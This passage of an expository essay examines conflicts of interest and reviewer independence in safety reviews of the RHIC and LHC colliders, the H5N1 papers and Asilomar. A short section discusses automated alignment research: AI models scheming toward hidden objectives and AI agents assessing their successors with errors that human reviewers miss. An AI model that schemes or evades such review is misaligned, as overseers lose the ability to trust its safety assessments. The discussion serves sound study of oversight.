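# Reviewer independence and conflicts of interest in reviews of high-risk experiments

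## The four reviews and the research now in question

Reviewers are independent when they have no ties to the people who want to carry out the experiment they are judging. Independence matters most for the few experiments that critics have suspected of endangering people far from the laboratory. Those people never agreed to the risk and depend on expert reviewers because they cannot assess it themselves. But the experts who understand such an experiment well enough to judge it have usually built their careers in the same field. They often have a conflict of interest, meaning that an interest such as money or career could distort a judgment they have a duty to make well.

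Scientists faced this problem with the first experiments that joined genes from different organisms (from 1974), at two particle colliders (1999, 2003 and 2008), and with two studies of bird flu (2011 and 2012). AI companies now face a version of it as they hand more of their safety research to AI systems.

### Two colliders, a virus and a new technique

Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, to smash gold nuclei together at high energy. In 1999, as the machine neared its start, Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* and raised the possibility that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned another possibility, "strangelets". He thought a strangelet disaster implausible too, but his remark seems to have started the wider controversy, according to *The Black Hole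 Case* (2009). That July the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked a committee of physicists to write a full report on the safety of each disaster scenario, according to the laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

There were three scenarios. First, a black hole might form and swallow the matter around it. Second, the collisions might set off vacuum decay. Some physicists suspect that empty space is not in its most stable state. A violent enough disturbance could tip it into another state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Third, a strangelet might form. This is a hypothetical speck of matter rich in strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could draw in atomic nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the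 Earth.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, saw no reason to delay the machine. Gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. They based their argument against vacuum decay on cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly cross space. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached the Earth, while experimenters expected roughly 2 × 10¹¹ at RHIC over ten years. The reviewers therefore put the chance of catastrophe at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter was stable in bulk, very small pieces of it lasted, a collision could make one, and its stable form carried a negative charge. They thought each of these conditions unlikely, and added that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions on its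 surface. They admitted that a determined sceptic could invent properties for strangelets that made the lunar evidence irrelevant, and they rested their case mainly on theory.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was to run at higher energies still. CERN's management requested a first safety study. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found "no basis for any conceivable threat", as Physics World reported. By 2008 theorists had written much more about microscopic black holes, and the management asked a second group to update the findings. Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC could not make a black hole at all, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow for tiny ones. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation,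 which no experiment had yet detected. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) therefore also asked what would happen if one lasted.

The simple cosmic-ray argument does not rule out danger from neutral black holes. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth at LHC energies or above often enough to equal about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, but whatever they create flies off at great speed, whereas new particles from the LHC would tend to move slowly. A stable black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun either way, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. But according to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, a neutral black hole from a cosmic ray would pass harmlessly through the Earth, while one from the LHC could remain. Ellis and colleagues therefore considered white dwarfs and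 neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even neutral black holes. If trapped black holes grew quickly, these stars would have disappeared long ago, but astronomers can still see them. If the black holes grew slowly, they would take billions of years to harm the Earth. The group found no basis for concern.

The president of CERN's governing council also wanted a separate opinion. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* listed the increasingly unlikely conditions needed for a black hole to be dangerous. One was that Hawking radiation would not occur, even though a process based on very similar physics did. The committee fully endorsed the group's verdict.

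The bird flu case began with experiments that scientists had already finished. The H5N1 virus rarely infected people, but more than half of the few it did infect had died, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2011 two teams, under Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* describing altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The fear was that someone could follow the papers to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the government on research open to misuse, what the journals should print. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would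 let others repeat the work. As NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made clear, the advice did not bind the authors or the editors. (NIH is the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency.)

The authors then revised their papers and presented new data, and the board met again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) record a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that withholding the information would damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's manuscript was "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted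 that surveillance systems could make much use of the data soon. Three weeks later, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the government accepted the majority's advice.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, which then copied it. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) warned that new genetic material might therefore spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make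 toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing viruses, to DNA able to copy itself. They also asked the NIH director to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end and on what terms. They agreed by an overwhelming majority that most of the work could go ahead with adequate safeguards (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*). The governing principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg,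 Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice (laboratory coats, no eating at the bench) to sealed laboratories with air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

### What the reviewers had to decide

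The collider panels assessed whether a collision could set off a catastrophe. That is a question of fact, and the value of the physics to be learned has no bearing on the answer. Other physicists could also redo the calculations, regardless of who had made them. But the facts alone could not settle how much risk was acceptable. Jaffe and colleagues declined to decide how small a probability would be small enough, and they did not attempt a risk analysis that weighed the odds against the size of the loss. They then ruled out a dangerous event "beyond any reasonable level of concern", a phrase that contains a judgment about which concerns are reasonable.

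The NSABB reviewed whether to publish the methods for making the altered viruses, which already existed. Its members had to weigh an uncertain benefit to public health against an uncertain chance of malicious use, without calculations like those made for the colliders. Wrongly withholding details would also have been easier to correct than wrongly publishing them. The board could withdraw its advice to hold back details, and did so within about four months, but nobody could have recalled a published method. The members thought the question had reached them too late, and urged officials to deal with such risks early in the research rather than when a paper is ready to print.

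The scientists at Asilomar wrote rules for a whole field, including experiments that no one had yet designed. They could not examine each case, so they sorted the work into broad classes and called the assignments interim. A mistake in such a rule recurs in every laboratory that follows it, but the scientists who wrote it can tighten or relax it as evidence comes in. Later correction would not have helped if a single collision could end the world, as some people feared.

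Technical knowledge counts for less the more a question depends on values rather than facts. Nuclear physicists have special authority on whether strangelets can form, and virologists on what a mutation does, but virologists have much less authority on how much pandemic risk the public should accept in return for better surveillance. The case for letting only insiders decide is therefore stronger for a collider than it was for H5N1 research or the rules on recombinant DNA.

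### Alignment research and its automation

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Researchers commonly study problems such as deception, sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards). The most serious concern is scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden objective. Researchers cannot test for scheming by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how far the results apply to powerful models in such situations.

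Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of the company's Claude model did most of the work of alignment research. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared findings with one another. Human researchers gave them little more than a vague starting point. The company deliberately chose a problem with a single numerical measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. It expects that the bottleneck may shift from thinking of ideas to checking them, and that some results could become very hard for people to verify.

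In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider where a full programme of this kind might lead. Each generation of AI agents would help to assess the safety of the next by estimating the probability that the new model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company would deploy the new model, which would then help to assess its own successor. The researchers argue that such assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents may also share training data and the same underlying model. If ten studies come from copies of one model with the same blind spot, a reviewer who counts them as ten independent studies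 will be far too confident.

Reviewers in such an assessment must decide whether a particular model is scheming, which is a question of fact, like the one about strangelets. But the collider panels could point to billions of years of natural collisions, and alignment reviewers have no comparable record for an AI system more capable than any before it. In most sciences, researchers can make up for poor judgment by trying again. In alignment, Bowkis and colleagues warn, the trial that exposes the mistake may be the deployment of a dangerous model. Their evidence is indirect, since they cite faults in current systems, such as convincing but false mathematical proofs, and infer what could go wrong in harder work that people cannot easily check.

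A mistake that one company's reviewers approve could spread beyond that company. Customers would use the model, and if it also did research, its errors could enter the evidence for later models. Methods also spread between companies. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, it also released the study's software so that others could use it to align their own models. Open release lets outsiders look for flaws that the first reviewers missed. But if outsiders miss a flaw too, several companies could train it into their systems, each reassured by the same tests.

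## Conflict of interest, bias and independence defined

People who write conflict-of-interest rules use the term "conflict of interest" to describe a reviewer's situation, which others can check without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. Experts sometimes hear the term as an accusation of dishonesty.

### A duty, an interest and a link between them

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest in medicine goes back to Dennis Thompson of Harvard, who set it out in 1993. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, adopted a version of it in 2009. Under the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, professionals have a conflict when their situation makes it more likely that a secondary interest will unduly sway their judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the person has a duty to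 serve, such as a patient's health. For someone reviewing a dangerous experiment, it is judging the danger correctly on behalf of the people exposed to it. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of them are legitimate, as is a physicist's wish for data, but that wish becomes a problem when the physicist's verdict on the danger also decides whether the experiment that would produce the data goes ahead.

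A conflict of interest exists whenever there is such a link, even if it sways no one. Bias is a systematic skew in a judgment, whatever its cause. Suppose a physicist who hopes to work at a new collider calculates the chance that it will make a black hole. A rival who would be glad to see the collider cancelled repeats the calculation and gets the same answer. The first physicist had a conflict of interest, but the answer shows no sign of bias.

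Bias can also occur without a conflict. In 1954 American weapons scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield five megatons. Their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium in the fuel, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, trapping some of the scientists in their bunkers. *The Black Hole Case* recounts that another test, Castle Romeo, also produced about three times the predicted yield because of the same mistake. Both estimates were too low, although the scientists had nothing to gain from underestimating the yield.

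Experts with a conflict of interest often say they would never let it influence them. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, replies that outsiders cannot establish anyone's motives and that experts do not always know their own. Other experts say people should judge the result, not who produced it. Thompson replies that most of those affected cannot judge the result, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This second defence is stronger for the collider reviews, because outsiders could check their calculations before the machines started.

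Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely the interest is to influence the decision and how much harm could follow. Influence is more likely if the interest is large, the relationship is long and close, and the person has wide discretion. The harm is more serious if many people would suffer it, and less so if colleagues without a conflict can review the decision. By these standards, even a modest stake deserves attention when an experiment might kill people all over the world. The same stake creates a more severe conflict when a physicist decides what risk is small enough than when they do a standard calculation, which leaves little discretion.

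The philosopher Michael Davis defines the problem by its effect on judgment. In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, he writes that an engineer can fail a client through lack of competence or lack of independence. A competent engineer lacks independence if pressures, loyalties or commitments make good work less likely. Davis discusses a researcher who sits on a committee awarding grants while applying for one. Even the researcher cannot know whether they will mark competing proposals down or "bend over backward to be fair" and mark them too generously.

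Valsan (2016), in *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment*, takes a similar view of trustees, company directors and others whom the law requires to act for someone else. Their interests can distort their judgment unpredictably, even when they honestly try to set those interests aside. If Davis and Valsan are right, readers cannot correct a conflicted reviewer's verdict by discounting it by a fixed amount. Studies of financial ties find a tendency to favour the sponsor across many cases, but a single reviewer may err in either direction.

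The National Academies call a hard choice between two duties a conflict of obligation, which is distinct from a conflict of interest. Their example is a doctor who must keep a patient's infection secret and also protect the people the patient might infect. The NSABB's members faced such a choice when they weighed better flu surveillance against the danger of misuse, and they would have faced it even if none of them had anything to gain.

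### Whether careers, data and beliefs count

Most rules concentrate on money because, according to Thompson, it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, though not necessarily more corrupting. Rules limited to money would miss much of what reviewers of dangerous experiments can gain. A physicist waiting for a new collider is more likely to want data and a career from it than financial profit.

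Many writers therefore define conflicts more broadly. *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, a position statement by the World Association of Medical Editors, includes friendships and rivalries, political and religious beliefs, institutional affiliations, and "intellectual passion", the tendency to favour a position one has already taken. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) defend this broader definition in *Understanding "interests"*, arguing that non-financial interests strongly influence behaviour and are often intertwined with financial ones.

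They also doubt that anyone can rank a professional's interests in advance, as Thompson's definition requires. A doctor who interrupts routine work to help their own distressed child reasonably puts a private interest first. This objection has less force for reviewers of dangerous experiments, because they have one narrow task and nobody thinks they should skew a risk estimate to help their careers.

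The broad definition is the more common one in medical journals. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, examined 206 articles and found that 96% treated non-financial interests as conflicts. But they searched for articles indexed under "conflict of interest", which they acknowledge could have favoured the broad view. Writers who reject the label may discuss the same influences under another name. Almost half of the articles were editorials, letters or other commentary, so the figure is better evidence of how people use the term than of how they should use it.

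The main objection to a broad definition is that it makes everyone conflicted. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, list interests that people have wanted to include, such as a researcher's training, discipline and personal experience. Every scientist has at least one of these. If every reviewer has a conflict, the term no longer helps anyone choose between reviewers, and a company's paid consultant seems no more conflicted than a professor who has opinions on the subject. In *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case, the judge considered the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to their research.

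Bero and Grundy also worry about who gets excluded, citing a study of American drug advisory committees from which experts had stepped aside because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each time, the resulting decision favoured industry, and no expert had been excluded for supporting a product. Bauer and colleagues found a related concern in the literature they reviewed, that the people with the fewest non-financial interests in a subject are also likely to know the least about it.

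Bero and Grundy suggest three signs that an interest amounts to a conflict. First, the person could in principle get rid of it, as an investigator can sell shares but cannot undo an education. Second, it pushes judgment in a predictable direction. Third, its influence can spread far beyond one person, as when a company sponsors a whole body of research. They apply these signs as rules of thumb and accept that personal relationships can create conflicts even though the effects are usually local.

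Their first two signs support counting as conflicts of interest some career interests that a rule about money would miss. General ambition does not count, because a scientist can become famous on either side of a controversy. But a physicist's planned experiment at the collider under review does count, because it gives the physicist a reason to want approval and the physicist could withdraw from it. The important distinction is therefore between interests that depend on the verdict and those that do not, and either kind can be financial or non-financial.

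A reviewer who stands to gain or lose anything depending on the verdict has a stake in it, and therefore a conflict of interest. Organisers can ask the reviewer to give up the stake or accept recusal, which means taking no part in the decision. Other influences, such as a reviewer's education or sincere opinions, may also cause bias. Reviewers cannot give these up on request, so organisers have to balance them by including people with different backgrounds and opinions.

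A prior belief does not by itself give a person a stake in the outcome. Under its policy, the IPCC (2024), the United Nations panel on climate science, treats a sincere opinion as a conflict only if the person stands to gain from it, and tells those who select authors to balance different perspectives. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for doctors, has used a stricter rule. Under its code, reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a clear opinion from one's own research or a public statement on the matter could count as a personal interest.

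Each approach makes sense for a different kind of belief. A physicist who privately thinks strangelets are impossible loses nothing by changing their mind, but one who has told newspapers that only fools worry about strangelets would be embarrassed to do so, and therefore has a reputational interest in the belief. *Beyond Money*, an article on doctors who refuse to provide treatments on moral grounds, adds that a belief can win a person recognition from colleagues who share it.

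Researchers' beliefs can distort results even when the researchers have nothing to gain. In one search for free quarks (the particles that make up protons, but existing on their own), researchers calculated electric charges that matched the predictions of theory. When they repeated the work with a random number hidden in the data until the end, so that they could not tell whether they were approaching the expected answer, the results no longer matched.

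Researchers have a stake in a verdict that would permit or restrict their research programme. The team whose experiment is under review clearly has one, as does a virologist elsewhere who plans to use the same method. Someone in a neighbouring field who might one day face similar rules has a weaker stake, but a panel made up entirely of such people could still lean towards the same verdict.

Whether a friendship creates a conflict of interest depends on how close it is. Someone reviewing a close friend's experiment has a stake in approving it, because rejection would hurt the friend and might end the friendship. A rivalry creates the opposite incentive. Mere acquaintance should not count, or small fields would have no reviewers left. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, found that some French grant reviewers routinely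 declined when they thought they might favour or disfavour an applicant, while others declined only if they felt unable to be impartial. The second practice relies on reviewers' judgment of their own impartiality, which the relationship may have affected.

### Four kinds of independence

American accountants' code of conduct refers to threats to "independence" and "objectivity" and does not use the term "conflict of interest" (Davis and Johnston, 2009, *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*). For reviews of dangerous experiments, independence has at least four parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others.

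Reviewers have independence of appointment if they were chosen by someone other than the body whose experiment they are judging. For example, the director of a laboratory might pick Tom, a physicist at a foreign university, to review the laboratory's new machine. Tom takes no money from the laboratory and plans no work there, but the director has read his papers and knows that he considers the danger imaginary. Tom says what he thinks, and the director gets the expected verdict. A disclosure form would not reveal the problem, because Tom has nothing to disclose.

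Independence of employment means that the body under review neither employs nor hosts the reviewers. A reviewer on the laboratory's staff lacks this independence even if a parliamentary committee appoints her against the director's wishes. The director could not choose a sympathetic reviewer but still controls her promotion, and her colleagues' jobs may depend on the machine under review. A visiting scientist whose salary comes from elsewhere may be in a similar position if their research depends on the laboratory's equipment.

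A review is independent of the experiment's funder if the funder does not control the review's money, staff, agenda or witnesses. Suppose a national academy appoints Ingrid as a reviewer. She works at a university with no connection to the laboratory, but the ministry that paid for the machine also pays for the review. Its officials draft the report, choose the witnesses and ask only whether the machine meets existing safety rules. Ingrid may answer honestly without considering whether the rules are adequate.

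A panel is independent of the profession only if some of the people deciding work outside every field that the verdict would permit or restrict. Suppose a court appoints and pays Paul and four other particle physicists, and writes the questions they must answer. None of them works for the laboratory. But if they found a danger, governments might stop similar experiments everywhere, and all five could lose research opportunities. Recusal would not help, because all five would have to step down. The court could instead add an epidemiologist and a judge, and keep the physicists for their knowledge.

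An outsider to the field may lack the other kinds of independence. A retired judge would have no career in physics to protect, but if the laboratory's director chose her and paid her fee, she might want to be hired again. She would also depend on others to explain the physics.

According to IAP, a partnership of the world's science academies, a position that looks like a conflict of interest may also give an expert the insight a panel needs. Some organisations therefore allow a waiver, a recorded decision to let someone with a conflict serve because the panel needs their expertise.

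### The argument from shared survival

Some people have argued that none of this matters when an experiment might destroy the world. LHC defenders sometimes asked how physicists could support a machine that would kill them and the children they love. The argument runs as follows:

1. The catastrophe would kill everyone, including the reviewers and their families.
2. The reviewers want themselves and their families to live far more than they want data, money or promotion.
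3. They would therefore lose much more than they could gain by approving an experiment that destroyed the world.
4. People in that position will insist on as much safety as anyone else would.
5. Their other interests therefore cannot distort the verdict, and independence would add nothing.

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson accepts that physicists want to live but denies that they will insist on as much safety as everyone else. The dispute is about small probabilities, since no one suspects physicists of approving an experiment that would probably destroy the Earth. People who gain more from an experiment may accept a larger risk, though still a small one.

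Someone who considers only their own prospects will accept an experiment if its value to them exceeds the chance of death multiplied by the value they place on their life. Suppose a physicist and a shopkeeper value their lives equally, but the experiment is worth a thousand times as much to the physicist. The physicist will then accept a thousand times the risk. If the shopkeeper's limit is one in a billion, the physicist's is one in a million. At any risk between the two, the physicist would approve the experiment and the shopkeeper would refuse it, although both want equally to live.

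A reviewer's fear for their own life also doesn't account for the risk to other people. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives the reviewer a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but with eight billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, measures such risks by expected deaths. He objects to letting the scientists a laboratory chooses to consult apply their own standards of acceptable risk, because those standards, however sincerely held, may differ from the public's.

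To show that physicists do accept larger risks, Johnson cites the RHIC panel's first draft, which called a margin "comfortable" when, by his reading, the upper limit on the risk was 1 in 5,000. One phrase, which the panel later withdrew, is weak evidence about a whole profession. But the reply requires only that physicists gain more from physics experiments than other people do, which is hard to deny.

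Wanting to survive does not make an estimate correct either, as the scientists in the Castle Bravo bunkers discovered. Johnson suggests that fear may even make people less careful. Cognitive dissonance is the distress of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's actions. Physicists who see themselves as caring would find it very painful to believe that they had spent their careers building something that could kill their children, so they might dismiss the evidence of the danger.

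Johnson then considers a physicist who privately suspects a much larger danger, perhaps a one-in-five or one-in-twenty chance of disaster, though Johnson sees no sign that the LHC posed anything like that risk. If the physicist speaks out and the machine runs safely, colleagues will laugh. If it destroys the world, nobody will survive to give the physicist credit. If the warning stops the machine, the physicist will be blamed for ending a great project and can never prove that the danger was real. Silence carries little risk to the physicist's reputation by comparison, because the physicist would not live long enough after a disaster to face much embarrassment.

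This part of his case is weaker, because it makes sense only if the physicist expects the machine to run regardless. A physicist who believed that speaking out could prevent a one-in-five chance of universal death would have an overwhelming reason to do it, whatever happened to their reputation. The argument from shared survival is therefore a good reason to trust that reviewers will not knowingly approve a large risk, but a much weaker reason to trust them about small risks or dangers they have failed to recognise. It is weaker still for an engineered flu virus, because a pandemic would not kill everyone, and reviewers who were wrong about it might well survive.

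## Independence of appointment: the RHIC review

In July 1999 John Marburger, the director of the laboratory that had built RHIC, appointed four physicists to review the collider's safety: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They finished their report at the end of September, the laboratory released it in early October, and the collider started up in 2000.

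The RHIC review had a modest precedent. The Bevalac, an older accelerator at Berkeley in California, also collided heavy nuclei, and some physicists had wondered whether it could create an abnormal form of matter that would keep growing. The 1979 report on that danger was one page long. Marburger's panel wrote more than twenty pages and set out its calculations so that other physicists could check them.

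### The director's choice

In his charge to the panel, as Jaffe and colleagues quote it, Marburger did not mention how large a risk the public should accept, and he did not assign anyone to make the strongest case for delay.

No outside regulator was in a position to choose different reviewers. The US Department of Energy owned the laboratory and, as Johnson (2016) explains in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, largely regulates the safety of its own research. When Congress reorganised nuclear regulation in 1974, it gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over commercial nuclear power but very little over the government's own laboratories. Studies by the commission later recommended that it regulate those laboratories too, which would remove an "inherent conflict of interest", but the reform stalled.

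Two members told the public what they thought before the panel reported. Wilczek's letter in *Scientific American*, which set off the strangelet controversy, had called a disaster implausible. In August, while the panel was still at work, Jaffe described the dilemma of Marburger, the laboratory's director, to MIT's student newspaper. Ignoring an "absurd safety question" would lead people to accuse Marburger of neglecting safety and hurt the laboratory's reputation, but appointing a panel would lead people to assume that the danger was real. Johnson infers that Brookhaven saw the matter mainly as a public relations problem. That goes further than Jaffe's remark, since a director can want both a good reputation and a correct answer. Still, Marburger had good reason to expect reassurance from a panel that included Wilczek.

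Jaffe and colleagues did not say whether anyone paid for the review. They disclosed that the Department of Energy, which had also paid for the collider, supported all four members' research. Such grants were common in American physics, and nothing suggests that any of them depended on the panel's verdict. The members' plans for RHIC mattered more, and the panel did not disclose them.

### What each member stood to gain

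In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson wrote that three of the four reviewers were experimental physicists who planned to work at RHIC and later did so. He cited Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge who had discussed the collider in a 2004 book on catastrophic risk. In fact, only two of the four, Busza and Sandweiss, were experimentalists. Johnson's later article drops the count and reports Posner's charge as being that each member either planned to take part in the RHIC programme or wanted its results for his own theoretical work, a description that fits all four.

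Busza had the most obvious stake. He led PHOBOS, one of the original experiments at RHIC, and a long delay would have left his detector idle. Sandweiss worked on STAR, a larger experiment at the same collider. Neither was on Brookhaven's staff, but both needed its collider for their research, so they were only partly independent of the laboratory.

Jaffe, a theorist, had co-written "Strange Matter", a 1984 paper on which the panel relied for much of its account of how strangelets would behave. He had reason to want the collider to run, but as a specialist in strange matter he also had something to gain if strange matter turned out to exist. Wilczek, another theorist, had helped to found the modern theory of the force that binds quarks together. RHIC would test that theory under new conditions by melting nuclei into a soup of quarks and gluons, the particles that carry the force. He had also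 published his opinion on strangelets, and a different finding by the panel would have embarrassed him.

These conflicts called for different remedies. Marburger could have replaced Busza and Sandweiss with experimentalists who had no plans at RHIC. Jaffe's knowledge was harder to replace, but he could have given evidence to a panel without sitting on it. Posner, as quoted by Johnson, worried that "career concerns can influence judgment in areas of scientific uncertainty". The four reviewers had to make many assumptions about a form of matter that nobody had ever seen, which left more room for bias than a textbook calculation that colleagues would check.

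### A second paper, from CERN

Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, examined the strangelet scenario at about the same time. Marburger had not appointed them, and they too concluded that RHIC was safe. But CERN was planning a similar experiment, ALICE, at the LHC. Johnson points out that a delay at RHIC could have led to one at CERN, so the three theorists had much the same interest as Marburger's appointees.

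Both groups looked for natural collisions like RHIC's and asked what a dangerous strangelet would have done. Marburger's panel considered the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets that came to rest there, the Moon would be a ball of strange matter by now.

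As with black holes at the LHC, differences in speed weaken the comparison with cosmic rays. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray might break up before it stopped, whereas one from RHIC's head-on collisions could emerge almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore made the worst-case assumption that strangelets form only when gold hits gold, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the collision as a whole. Under that assumption, the Moon's survival does not show that RHIC is safe, so they considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in deep space. A slow strangelet made there would eventually drift into a newly forming star and destroy it in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so such events must be rare.

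This argument also has a gap. A strangelet might last more than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to do harm at RHIC, yet decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded this in a revised version of their report in 2000, though they thought such a lifetime unlikely. They thanked two people for correspondence about it: Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, and Walter Wagner, whose letter about black holes had started the controversy.

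### Ceilings on the risk

Evidence of this kind puts an upper bound on the risk but does not estimate it. Someone who has driven over a bridge a thousand times can conclude that the chance of collapse on each crossing is probably no more than about one in a thousand, but the true chance may be far smaller, or zero.

Kent asked whether the ceilings for RHIC were low enough to reassure anyone by themselves. He multiplied each by the world's population, then about six billion. For the CERN theorists' main bound, 2 in 100 million over ten years, the sum is:

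2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

The table shows the results of the same arithmetic for the other bounds. "Lower energies" means the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, where the panel thought strangelets were more likely to form.

| Evidence and assumption | Bound in 1999 | Bound in 2000 | Expected deaths if the risk equalled the latest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
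| Moon: gold hitting iron, lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, RHIC energies | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, RHIC energies | no useful bound | no useful bound | – |
| Stars: rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | unchanged | 120 |
| Stars: destruction over a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | unchanged | 12,000 |

These figures are not forecasts. Kent stresses that the true risk is exactly zero if physicists' current understanding is right. But if people set that understanding aside and rely on the bound, he argues, they should ask whether they would go ahead knowing that the risk was as high as the bound allows. He asks readers to imagine that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people, which no government would have approved. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain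 loss of the same expected number of lives, so a risk at the bound would be unacceptable too.

De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the number of people on Earth. He had a point if he feared newspapers would report 120 deaths as a prediction. But his objection fails as a reply to Kent, because the CERN group had offered the bound as proof of safety, and whether a risk is acceptable depends on how many people it could kill.

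Kent also compared the bounds with existing rules. British radiation authorities wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk until it fell below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill only a handful of people. Scaled from about five deaths to six billion, the same standard allows a risk of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The CERN theorists' main bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times higher. If future generations count equally, Kent's limit falls to 10⁻²².

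Kent admits that such limits may look utopian. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a more lenient test, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. The asteroid risk is about one in a billion a year. The CERN theorists' main bound nearly passes this test, while the panel's weakest lunar bound misses by a factor of a thousand. Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable natural danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on people.

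### The "comfortable margin"

In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that two of their lunar calculations left "a comfortable margin of error". One implied a bound of about 1 in 10,000. Kent thought no sane person would offer the public such a figure as reassurance, so he suspected the panel had misunderstood its own result.

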